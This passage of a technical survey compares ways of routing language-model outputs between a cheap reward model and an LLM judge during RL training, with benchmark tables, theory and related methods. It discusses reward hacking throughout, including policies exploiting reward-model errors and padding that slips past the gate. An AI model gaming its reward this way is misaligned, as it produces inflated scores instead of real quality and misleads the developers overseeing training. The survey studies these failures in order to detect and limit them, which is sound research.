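Combining two scorers can also produce cycles. Suppose that in the original example the gate sends answers 1 and 4 to the judge instead, and the judge prefers answer 4. The reward model still prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 4, so the preferences form a cycle. If the answers have a single true order, at least one of these preferences is wrong. The system averages each row without checking for contradictions, which gives advantages of −0.60, −0.13, 0.67 and 0.07 for answers 1 to 4.

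Averaging is a sensible response. For any complete matrix of differences, one set of scores, unique up to a constant, has differences that best fit the matrix by least squares. Applying RLOO to those scores gives exactly the row averages. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by the same amount, each answer's win cancels its loss, so the policy gets no push from verdicts that contain no information about the order.

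Wang and colleagues explicitly remove cycles from the judge's preferences. Their judge compares every pair of answers several times. The procedure then accepts the verdicts in order of vote margin, largest first, and discards any that would complete a cycle. Each answer's reward is proportional to the number of answers ranked below it.

If we used the size of the difference instead of votes in the example, this procedure would keep the judge's verdict and discard the 0.4 preference for answer 1 over answer 2. The final order would be 3, 2, 4, 1, whereas averaging puts answer 4 ahead of answer 2.

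The repair made a modest difference in training. Wang and colleagues evaluated their policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a language model compares a policy's answers to 805 open-ended prompts with a reference model's answers. The repair raised the win rate by 0.6 percentage points when the judge had 3 billion parameters and by 1.9 points when it had 8 billion. All the verdicts in that experiment came from one judge. In a hybrid, a verdict of 2 would usually override the reward model's smaller differences, so the repair would mostly discard the reward model's preferences.

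### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

Xu and colleagues tried four thresholds on the test sets. For each threshold, they also tried sending the judge the same number of pairs chosen at random. The recovered shares in the last column follow from the accuracies.

| Test set | Escalated share | Gate | Random choice | Recovered by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% |
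| | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 14% |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 38% |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 66% |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 86% |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0% |
| | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% | 3% |
| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 18% |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 43% |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 69% |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 100% |

The gate beat random choice at every budget. On RewardBench, the first calls helped most, with 9.2% of the calls recovering 38% of the judge's advantage. On RM-Bench, the share of the advantage recovered was at every budget only about 1.6 to 1.7 times the share of pairs escalated. Even at the largest budget, the judge could have corrected many errors in the pairs the gate accepted. Its advantage was about 11 percentage points on those pairs, compared with about 32 on the pairs it received.

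Uncertainty is only a weak guide to individual errors. The poster by Xu and colleagues reports that the rank correlation between a pair's uncertainty and the reward model's accuracy was −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. A correlation of this size is enough to do much better than chance when choosing thousands of pairs, but the gate will often accept a wrong verdict from the reward model or send a pair to the judge when the reward model was right.

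The gate misses more of the reward model's errors when style is misleading, and a policy would learn to exploit these errors. With 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs sent to the judge, the gate recovered 94% of the judge's advantage on easy comparisons and 77% on normal ones, but only 60% on hard ones, in which the wrong answer has the richer style. Accuracy on the hard comparisons rose from 44.9% to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone.

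A judge can be worth calling even if it has no average advantage over the reward model, as the results for ordinary chat on RewardBench show. Neither scorer alone got more than 95.8% of these pairs right, but the hybrid got 98.3%. Choosing pairs for the judge at random, with the same number of calls, gave 95.5% accuracy. The judge must have corrected errors among the uncertain pairs while making its own errors mostly on pairs that the reward model already had right.

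How impressive the totals are depends on the reward model, which was trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs and had a lot of room for improvement. A stronger reward model would leave the judge fewer errors to correct, and it is unclear whether the gate would identify the remaining errors as easily.

### Time saved

Sending fewer pairs to the judge reduced the time by less than it reduced the number of calls. Escalating 24.1% of the RewardBench pairs took 540 seconds, which is 49% of the 1,113 seconds it took to judge every pair.

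Part of the reason is that the reward model takes 107 seconds regardless of how many pairs go to the judge. The judge also takes longer over uncertain pairs, presumably because they are harder and make it write more reasoning. The same number of random pairs took 361 seconds in total.

A few very slow calls may also have inflated the 540 seconds. The next threshold added 551 calls but only 69 seconds, in which the server's limit of 200 requests a minute would allow just 230 calls. The extra calls must therefore have filled time that the smaller run spent waiting for its last responses.

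The comparison is probably more reliable on RM-Bench, which had more than 5,000 judge calls at the largest budget. There, judging uncertain pairs added 19% more time than judging the same number of random pairs. The simple formula for a hybrid's running time assumes that all judge calls take equally long, so it will somewhat underestimate the time when the gate works.

A comparison at equal time is therefore fairer to random choice than one at equal calls. On RewardBench, the gate reached 90.6% in 540 seconds, and random choice reached 89.1% in 541 seconds with many more calls. On RM-Bench, the gate reached 76.6% in 2,200 seconds. Interpolating between the measured points suggests that random choice would have reached about 74.8% in that time, which would reduce the gate's lead from 3.1 points to a little under 2.

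The request limit matters less during training. A batch of 256 prompts contains 1,536 pairs, of which the system sent about 92, 138 and 276 to the judge under the three thresholds. Even 276 requests take only about a minute and a half at 200 a minute, and the system sends them asynchronously, so other work can continue. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during a run to stay within the limit. They don't report how long their training runs took, so the judge's effect on total training time is unknown.

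### The trained policies

The same threshold escalated far fewer pairs in training than on the test sets. At 1.30, the gate sent 42.5% of the RewardBench pairs to the judge but only 9.0% of the training pairs. Most likely, the policy's answers resembled the reward model's training data more closely than the test sets did, since RM-Bench in particular contains answers written to mislead. A developer therefore can't choose a threshold on a benchmark and expect the same judge costs in training. Even the lowest threshold in the training runs, 1.20, escalated just 18.3% of the pairs. The large recovered shares were measured at escalation rates of 42.5% and 44.1%, which no training run reached.

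Xu and colleagues trained seven policies, one without a judge, three with the gate and three with random choice. For random choice, the system counted the pairs above the threshold in each batch and then sent that many random pairs to the judge. The evaluation used three public tests:

- Arena-Hard reports how often GPT-4.1 prefers the policy's answer to one from an early version of GPT-4.
- AlpacaEval 2.0 makes a similar comparison with GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the tendency of language-model judges to favor long answers.
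- MT-Bench asks GPT-4 Turbo to rate two-turn conversations from 1 to 10.

| Policy | Pairs judged | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 24.5% | 22.3% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.4% | 7.65 |
| Gate | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.65 |
| Gate | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.3% | 7.63 |
| Gate | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.5% | 7.71 |
| Random choice | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 7.71 |
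| Random choice | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.1% | 7.41 |
| Random choice | 17.5% | 28.5% | 26.0% | 7.45 |

The gate appears to help. Training with the reward model alone raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 3.6 points, and sending 18.3% of the pairs to the judge added another 1.7 points. On AlpacaEval, sending 6.6% was enough to get most of the improvement. Average answer length hardly differed between policies trained with and without the gate, so the extra wins don't come from longer answers. The evaluators were GPT models rather than the judge used in training, so the policies weren't simply learning their evaluators' preferences, although different language models may well prefer similar answers.

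However, the measurements are too noisy to establish this. On Arena-Hard, the confidence interval is 27.6% to 31.7% for the policy with 18.3% of its pairs judged and 26.2% to 29.7% for the policy without a judge. If these are ordinary 95% intervals with independent errors, the gap of 1.7 points is only about 1.2 standard errors, and researchers usually look for about two. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs with different random seeds, and the results appear to rest on one run per setting.

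Sending a random 6.4% of pairs to the judge gives an idea of how large the noise may be. The resulting policy did worse than the one trained without a judge on Arena-Hard (26.5% against 28.1%), but slightly better on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. Perhaps the judge's fixed verdicts of 2 and −2 did harm when they replaced graded scores that were already accurate. That would be a reason not to mix the two scales, but it wouldn't explain why the other tests disagree. Ordinary variation explains both the drop and the disagreement, and if it can produce a drop of 1.6 points, it can also produce a gain of 1.7.

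The consistency of the results is better evidence for the gate. At all three thresholds, the policy trained with the gate scored higher than its counterpart trained with random choice, by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard and 0.5 to 1.2 points on AlpacaEval. However, both tests measure the same three pairs of policies, and the gated policy would score higher in all three pairs one time in eight even if the gate made no difference.

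The experiment also can't show how much of the judge's quality the policy recovered, because that calculation requires the score of a policy trained on the judge alone, which Xu and colleagues did not train. If that policy had a win rate of 30% on Arena-Hard, the gate would have recovered about 90% of the judge's advantage with 18.3% of the calls. If its win rate were 35%, the gate would have recovered 25%, barely better than the straight line for random escalation. Training it would have taken 116,736 judge calls, or almost ten hours at 200 requests a minute. Xu and colleagues mention limited resources and budget.

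The results also don't show whether the gate still works once the policy starts to exploit the reward model. The runs lasted 76 batches, and Xu and colleagues report only the total number of judge calls, not how the share of pairs sent to the judge changed during training. A rising share would suggest that the policy was producing responses unfamiliar to the reward model and that the gate was detecting them. A flat share could mean that nothing had changed, or that the policy was exploiting errors the reward model made with low uncertainty.

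### What judging every pair can do for a policy

Wang and colleagues provide part of the missing comparison, though with a different judge. They trained an ordinary reward model and a judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model on the same 40,500 human preferences. The judge learned to write reasoning before its verdict, with the help of annotators' written explanations. They then trained policies based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, using eight answers per prompt. Each policy used a single scorer throughout, with no gate.

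| Source of the reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Judge's probability that the answer beats a reference answer | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
| Number of wins against the other seven answers | 38.7% | 13.2 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per pair and cycle repair | 40.0% | 15.2 hours |

Replacing the reward model with a judge of the same size and counting its wins raised the win rate by 5.5 points and the training time by about 60%. So a judge's advantage can improve the trained policy by more than the one or two points Xu and colleagues measured with a gate. The two sets of win rates aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different training data, group sizes and evaluators.

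In the second row, converting the judge's verdicts into a probability against one reference answer gained only 2.6 points over the reward model. To check whether win counting did better only because it used more calls, Wang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of calls to a judge with 3 billion parameters. Counting wins led to a win rate of 36.4%, compared with 32.8% for a majority vote over repeated verdicts on the reference comparison and 30.1% for averaging their probabilities. How the system turns verdicts into rewards can therefore matter as much as whether it calls a judge. The recovered share on RewardBench does not measure this step, because the benchmark counts only which answer won.

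Wang and colleagues also tested a method that may suit hybrids with large groups. It compares each new answer with a few stored answers, written before training by a fixed reference policy. With 64 new answers per prompt and eight stored ones, it needs 512 comparisons, while comparing every pair of new answers would take 2,016. With eight new answers and eight stored ones, it reached a win rate of 39.4% in 10.6 hours. The stored answers don't improve as the policy does, so the standard of comparison stays the same. A gate could also escalate the uncertain comparisons in this method, but Wang and colleagues did not try one.

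As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of Xu and colleagues' policy results, or another system that routes between a reward model and a judge while a policy trains. Related work has mostly used fixed test sets. For example, *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trains a small network to decide, under a fixed compute budget, when a judge should reason before its verdict, and tests this on benchmarks including RewardBench and JudgeBench.

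## Sending high-scoring and disputed samples to the judge

Xu and colleagues' router sends the judge only pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, so the reward model's confident mistakes enter the policy's reward unchecked. A router can instead send the highest-scoring answers, however confident the reward model is, or the samples on which two cheap graders disagree. The evidence for these alternatives is mostly indirect. It comes from theory about which reward errors matter and from experiments with related systems, such as answer checkers for mathematics.

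### The case for checking the highest scores

The argument for sending high-scoring samples to the judge is that training favors the answers that score highest and high scores are more likely than others to be overestimates, so errors in high scores do the most harm.

That training favors high scores follows from its objective. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the objective is

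$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The optimal policy then puts 63% of its probability on the top-scoring tenth of the answers and 0.7% on the lower half. A real training run moves toward this optimum but stops short of it.

High scores tend to be overestimates because selecting for a high score also favors answers whose errors raised their scores. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 64 scores averages about 3.3 above the mean, but only half of that comes from quality. The chosen answer is therefore about 1.7 better than the mean on average, while the best of the 64 is about 2.3 better. More samples still improve the choice in this example, but they can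 make it worse if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality.

Some of the support for this step also comes from argument. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that drawing more samples makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, point out that when every answer to a hard prompt is bad, the risk of accepting one grows with the number of samples. They trained a reward model that can also detect whether an answer is good enough, and sampled in small batches until one was, which reduced reliability failures by 70%.

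*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the effect during training. A language model checked the policy's answers to medical and science questions against a list of criteria, and a panel of reference judges checked the same answers. As the reward rose, the policies improved, but they also gained credit for criteria that the panel judged unmet. This happened less with a checker that agreed with the panel 92% of the time than with one that agreed 76% to 82% of the time, but it still happened.

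### How much errors at the top cost

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, work out what such errors cost. They assume that scores and true quality both run evenly from 0 to 1, like percentiles among the starting policy's answers. If $q(u)$ is the true quality of answers with score $u$, the trained policy beats the starting policy with probability

$$W = \frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

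The table applies this formula to four scorers. Each one ranks all answers correctly except for the part that it puts in reverse order.

| Part in reverse order | Random pairs ranked correctly | Win rate, $\beta = 0.1$ | Win rate, $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Lower half | 75% | 89.8% | 99.0% |
| Top half | 75% | 59.5% | 51.0% |
| Top tenth | 99% | 89.0% | 91.0% |

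A scorer that fails on the lower half and one that fails on the top half would both get 75% accuracy on a test set of random pairs. Training with the first produces a nearly perfect policy, while training with the second produces one that barely improves on its starting point when the KL penalty is weak. The formula also suits a gate, because the exponential weight depends on the score, which is available to the gate, rather than on the unobserved true quality.

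The theory assumes that answers with the same score have the same true quality, which rules out random errors, and that scores are percentiles, which real scores are not. The experiments in the paper give the conclusion some support. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini checked answers against the list. The resulting scores agreed with GPT-4.1's preference on 66.2% of pairs of weak answers but only 40.3% of pairs of strong ones. Strong answers often meet the same criteria and therefore tie. Ties counted as errors, so the second figure does not mean that the scorer was worse than chance.

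Zhang, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 refine the criteria by looking for differences between two example answers. They compared using two good examples with using two great ones:

| Examples | Accuracy, weak answers | Accuracy, strong answers | Policy's win rate, health | Policy's win rate, finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Two good answers | 67.9% | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
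| Two great answers | 66.7% | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |

The great examples helped more on strong answers and less on weak ones, and the policies trained on them were better. This fits the theory, but the great examples also gave higher average accuracy across the two groups, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy on strong answers. Adding more varied examples lowered accuracy on strong answers from 49.2% to 47.9%, yet the policies improved slightly on every test. This goes against the theory, but differences this small could be chance. In longer runs, the policies trained on the initial criteria peaked early and then got worse, while those trained on the best criteria didn't decline until late in training.

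GPT-4.1 also judged the trained policies, so these results measure agreement with one language model. The scorer that did so badly on strong answers was itself a language model with a rubric, so a hybrid that sends high-scoring samples to a judge needs a judge that can tell excellent answers apart.

### A shortlist of eight

Suppose the policy writes 64 answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them all in 64 forward passes, and the judge picks the best of the eight that score highest. The developer can then show that answer to a user or train the policy on it.

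The number of judge calls depends on how the judge compares the eight. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) finds the best of $N$ answers with a pairwise model in $N-1$ comparisons. It shuffles the answers, compares the first two, and then compares the winner so far with each remaining answer in turn.

| Answers compared | Winner only | Every pair |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 63 calls | 2,016 calls |
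| Shortlist of eight | 7 calls | 28 calls |

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. In the seven-call version, one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer. Comparing all 28 pairs tests each answer against the seven others and produces a full ranking.

In the example with normally distributed errors, the reward model's choice was 1.7 better than the mean. A perfect judge would find an answer about 2.2 better than the mean if it saw only the shortlist, and 2.3 better if it saw all 64 answers. The shortlist would recover roughly 80% of the judge's advantage with 11% of the calls. This estimate depends heavily on the errors being independent. If the reward model overrates padding, padded answers may take all eight places on the shortlist, and the judge can only choose the best of them. There doesn't seem to be a published experiment in which a judge ranks a reward model's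 shortlist, so it's unclear how close real systems come to this estimate.

A developer could also use the shortlist in reinforcement learning by reassigning the eight highest scores in the judge's order. This keeps the group's mean and standard deviation the same, so the advantages of the other 56 answers don't change. The judge also doesn't need to give numerical scores. But even the answer the judge ranks last would get the eighth-highest score in the group.

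A scorer that picks answers well may not be good for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for choosing the best of $N$ answers, but can train a worse policy than a less accurate one. Training also depends on the path the policy takes toward the best answers.

### Reward errors that do little harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze that path. In the simplest version of their model, training on one prompt changes the logit of an answer, the number that the policy turns into a probability, at the rate

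$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. A likely answer with a fairly good reward can therefore gain probability faster than an unlikely answer with an excellent one.

Take an excellent answer with a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and bad ones with a reward of −1 for the rest. The average is −0.62. The logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.284, and that of the excellent answer at only 0.016. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its logit falls slightly and the excellent answer's rises at 0.020, so the policy heads for the excellent answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the accurate reward can delay training by any length of time if the excellent answer is unlikely enough at the start. They sort errors accordingly:

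| Reward error | Effect |
|---|---|
| The wrong score is below the policy's starting average | Usually benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| The answer is very unlikely under the starting policy | Benign |
| A mediocre answer, more likely than the best one, scores low | Can speed up training |
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Can lead to reward hacking |
| A bad answer, more likely than the best one, gets a middling score | Can slow training down |

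A gate tuned to accuracy treats every corrected verdict as equally valuable. By this account, it wastes judge calls on pairs in which both answers score below the policy's average, and it can do harm by correctly raising a mediocre answer's score. A gate that skips answers below the group's average score would avoid the wasted calls without extra computation, since the training algorithm already computes that average.

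*Chasing the Tail* also concludes that errors on low scores matter little, but its formula doesn't account for beneficial errors. The formula describes the end of training, while Shang and colleagues describe how long training takes to get there. A developer who can run only a limited number of updates has reason to consider both.

It is unclear how far the categories apply outside the theory, because the proofs cover only a simple kind of policy with one prompt and exact gradients. To test the idea on real models, Shang and colleagues changed the usual accuracy measure so that it ignores an error when the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. They trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the true reward. The new measure usually predicted the gains from training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below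 0.4 and some were negative. These results are too weak to justify designing a gate around the categories, but they are a good reason not to choose a gate by accuracy alone.

In another experiment, a model had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one was much easier at the start, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while giving credit only for satisfying both led it to learn both. For other pairs of constraints, partial credit worked as well or better. A judge that grades middling answers generously could stall learning in the same way.

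### Good answers with low scores

A gate that sends only high-scoring answers to the judge never corrects the score of a good answer that the reward model underrates. GRPO and RLOO make this worse because their updates lower the probability of answers with below-average scores, including these good ones, so the judge is even less likely to receive one. Shang and colleagues' exception for the best answer covers this case.

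The opposite gate sends low-scoring samples to a second scorer. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this gate for mathematics, where a program compares the policy's final answer with a reference answer. The program often rejects correct answers because of their form. In one case the reference was "A stopped clock shows the correct time more often", and the policy's answer was "stopped". Xu, Li and colleagues had two large language models check about 226,000 answers that the program had rejected. In 38.5% of cases, both models marked the answer correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake.

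TinyV is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 159,000 examples to output "True" or "False". If the program accepts an answer, the reward is 1 and TinyV does not run. If the program rejects it, TinyV receives the question, the reference answer and the policy's final answer, and its output determines the reward.

The correction matters most early in training, when correct answers are rare. When the program graded the answers, about half of the prompts had no correct answer among the eight that the policy wrote, so GRPO could learn nothing from those prompts. The share was 35% when the large language models did the grading.

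The table shows accuracy after training. HardVerify-Math contains 250 questions that Xu, Li and colleagues chose because the program tends to reject correct answers to them.

| Starting model | Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Program only | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% |
| | With TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Program only | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% |
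| | With TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% |

TinyV added 6% to the training time. A version that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict performed about as well, but training with it took 53.7 hours instead of 18.7. The gains are clear on questions that the program grades badly, but small or mixed on others. The program was also known to reject correct answers to the training questions, so the experiment shows how the gate performs under favorable conditions.

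The design works because the program rarely accepts a wrong answer, so only its rejections need checking again. A reward model errs in both directions, and good answers probably make up much less than 38.5% of those it scores low. This makes rescuing them harder, particularly with a lenient judge. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, reports that one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. If 10 of 100 low-scoring answers were good, such a judge would rescue about 8 of them and promote about 30 bad ones. With TinyV's mix of 38.5 correct answers in 100, it would rescue about 32 and promote about 21 bad ones.

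Some reward models instead reject correct answers more often than they accept wrong ones. The same review mentions a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. A developer should therefore measure both kinds of error, for the reward model and the judge, before deciding whether the judge should check high-scoring or low-scoring samples.

### When two cheap verdicts conflict

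A sample is disputed when two reward models pick different answers, or when one pairwise reward model picks a different answer after the order of the answers is swapped. A dispute is binary, unlike the variance of an ensemble's scores, which measures how far apart they are.

The swap test needs no extra computation in a system like Xu and colleagues' router, which already runs every pair in both orders. But it adds little information beyond the margin. Suppose the model favors answer 1 by an amount $m$, apart from any effect of order, and adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first. The two orders then favor answer 1 by $m+b$ and $m-b$, so the verdicts conflict only if $b$ is larger than $m$. The test therefore mostly finds pairs with small margins, including pairs of equally good answers that a judge can't usefully separate.

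Comparing two different reward models can expose errors that one of them makes with confidence. Suppose each is right on 80% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 32% of pairs and are both wrong on 4%. A judge that is right on 90% of the disputed pairs would bring the hybrid's accuracy to 92.8%. If the models share most of their errors and are both wrong on 12% of pairs, they disagree on only 16%, and the same judge would bring the accuracy to 86.4%. The second case needs half as many judge calls, but three times as many errors never reach the judge, so developers should look for reward models with different training data or designs.

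*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sends disputed labels to people. GPT-4o labels a set of answer pairs, and a reward model trains on those labels. The system then ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o's label. A label near the bottom contradicts the pattern the reward model learned from the other pairs, which suggests the label is wrong. The system automatically reverses the labels at the very bottom, and people label the pairs just above them. The reward model then trains again on a mixture of the human labels and the GPT-4o labels it agrees with most.

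With human labels for 6% of the pairs in a dataset of conversations with assistants, accuracy on new pairs rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. With 7% in a dataset of summaries, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. Labeling the same number of random pairs helped much less. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues also trained policies on the labeled conversations and measured how often their answers beat those of the starting model:

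| Source of the labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labeled by people | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with disputed pairs labeled by people | 58.1% |
| People only | 55.7% |

These numbers do not show that choosing disputed pairs helped. The full method also repeats each human label four times in the training data and leaves out many doubtful GPT-4o labels. Without these two steps, human labels on disputed pairs brought accuracy on the conversations to 75.8% after five rounds, compared with 75.7% without any human labels and 87.7% with the full method. The few corrected labels evidently had little influence among thousands of uncorrected ones. A hybrid that uses each verdict directly as a reward doesn't have this problem.

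Disputed samples may not need a judge when answers are simply right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that most samples on which verifiers disagreed were incorrect, so a developer without the budget to send them to a judge could reject them by default.

### Answers that never reach the judge

Each of these gates fails to escalate some answers that the reward model overrates, and training can push the policy toward producing them. Suppose that two kinds of padding each raise the reward model's score by one point without improving the answer. The gate escalates 80% of answers with the first kind and 10% of answers with the second, and the judge always removes the extra point. The first kind then still earns an average of 0.2 points, and the second earns 0.9. The policy will learn from the rewards alone to prefer the second kind, which the gate usually misses.

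Different gates miss different errors. An uncertainty gate misses confident errors, and a dispute gate misses errors that both models share. A gate with a fixed score threshold misses answers whose inflated scores fall just below it. A gate that sends the top eight of every 64 answers to the judge is harder to avoid, because some answers always rank highest. But if all eight have the same flaw, ranking them against each other won't reveal it.

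The claim that a gated policy would drift this way is an argument, and the experiments that support it used a single scorer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers for mathematics were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed answers but easier for a policy to exploit in training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a policy trained against a reward model that grades each step of a solution. Rewording the policy's answers removed 43% of its gain in reward, which means that much of what it had learned was a style that the reward model scored highly. Nobody seems to have measured whether a gate slows such learning or only redirects it.

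Random checks can reveal the drift, because the policy can't influence which accepted samples the judge sees. Each of Xu and colleagues' batches had 1,536 pairs, so checking 1% would take about 15 extra judge calls. Suppose the judge normally disagrees with 10% of the accepted verdicts, and a new kind of padding raises this to 20%. In one batch, the expected number of disagreements rises from 1.5 to 3, which could easily be chance. Over ten batches, it rises from 15 to 30, which is unlikely to be chance. But ten batches were about an eighth of that training run, and a flaw that affects one pair in 200 would be too rare to distinguish from random variation. Reading the judge's explanations may reveal a pattern sooner than counting its disagreements.

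Checks at this rate hardly change what the policy learns, since 99% of the inflated rewards stay in place. They are useful only if the developer responds by escalating more samples, retraining the reward model or stopping the run. Some of the checks should go to people or to a judge that isn't used to compute the reward, because the usual judge can't reveal flaws it overlooks.

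## Retraining the reward model on fresh judge labels

Occasional checks by the judge leave most inflated rewards in place. Retraining the reward model on the judge's labels for the policy's current answers corrects more of them, but only until the policy starts producing answers that the new labels don't cover.

### Why a distilled reward model goes stale

Suppose a reward model can measure only the length of an answer, and the ideal answer has 300 words. The starting policy writes between 100 and 250 words, so the judge prefers the longer answer in almost every pair, and the reward model learns that longer is better. The policy improves until its answers reach 300 words, but the reward model's scores keep rising with length, so the policy continues to 500 words. More labels on early answers would not prevent this, because they would support the same rule.

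*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the problem formally. Let $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average training loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of answers from policy $\pi$. Unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers lead to the parameters $\theta_1$ that minimize $L^{\pi_1}$. For the later policy $\pi_t$, the best parameters are the $\theta_t$ that minimize $L^{\pi_t}$, so

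$$L^{\pi_t}(\theta_1) \ge L^{\pi_t}(\theta_t).$$

The two sides are usually equal only at the first update. A more flexible network could in principle learn that quality rises up to 300 words and then falls, but it would need labels on long answers, which the starting policy rarely writes.

Fresh labels can also make a reward model worse on old answers. If the length-based model trains only on pairs from the later policy, with answers of 400 to 600 words, it learns that shorter is better. That corrects the later policy but would harm the original one if the developer restarted from it. Whether to keep old labels therefore depends partly on which policy the developer will continue training.

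### The relabeling loop

Relabeling can take the following form:

1. The judge labels answers from the starting policy, and the reward model trains on the labels.
2. The policy trains on the reward model's scores, either for a fixed number of updates or until a check shows that quality is falling.
3. The current policy writes new answers.
4. The developer selects some of them for labeling, at random or by a measure of how informative their labels would be.
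5. The judge labels the selected answers.
6. The reward model trains on the new labels, with or without the old ones.
7. Training continues from the current policy or restarts from the original one, and the loop returns to step 2.

Protein design uses a similar loop, with laboratory measurements in place of the judge. In *Structure-aware Reinforcement Learning for Protein Directed Evolution* by Nie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), the policy trains only on scores from a proxy model. After each round, the proxy model trains on a limited number of new measurements (96 or 128 in the benchmarks).

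All rewards in this loop come from the reward model, so a group of answers never mixes two kinds of score, as it can with a router. The judge can also label answers in the background, because policy updates don't have to wait for it.

### Teaching a proxy with written critiques

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested the loop on two tasks that have no answer key. In one, the open model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the other, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment and planned the best first experiment for each. A stronger model stood in for a human expert, with Claude Opus 4.1 grading the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 grading the plans. The grader wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then scored it from 0 to 100.

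The lower-compute scorer, which Ye and Benton call the proxy, starts from the same model as the policy. In most versions, it also writes out its assessment before giving a score, so it needs much more compute than a reward model that runs a single forward pass, though still less than the expert. The savings in this study are in the number of expert labels.

Training directly on the expert's scores raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Ye and Benton report what share of that gain each cheaper method achieved:

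| How the proxy uses expert labels | Labels, stories | Gain achieved, stories | Labels, plans | Gain achieved, plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | – | 8% | – | 39% |
| Rewritten grading rubrics | About 3,000 in total | Up to 35% | 30 times fewer than direct training | About 35% |
| Fine-tuning, fewest labels | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | About 80% | 3,000, then 1,500 per update | 100% |
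| Fine-tuning, more labels | 9,000, then 4,500 per update | About 80% | – | – |
| Fine-tuning, most labels | 20,000, then 10,000 per update | 100% | 6,000, then 3,000 per update | 100% |

These percentages measure progress from the untrained policy, while the recovered share measures it from a policy trained on the unchanged proxy alone. After conversion, the 80% for fine-tuning on stories becomes 78%. For the rubrics, 35% becomes 29% on stories and slightly less than zero on plans, where the unchanged proxy did just as well.

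The story version that used the fewest labels needed up to 20 times fewer than direct training. The paper's ratios imply about 150,000 expert labels for direct training and 7,500 for this version, which is consistent with an initial batch and three updates. The fine-tuned proxy applied what it learned from those labels to every story it scored, whereas a router that sent a random 5% of stories to the expert would correct the scores of only those stories.

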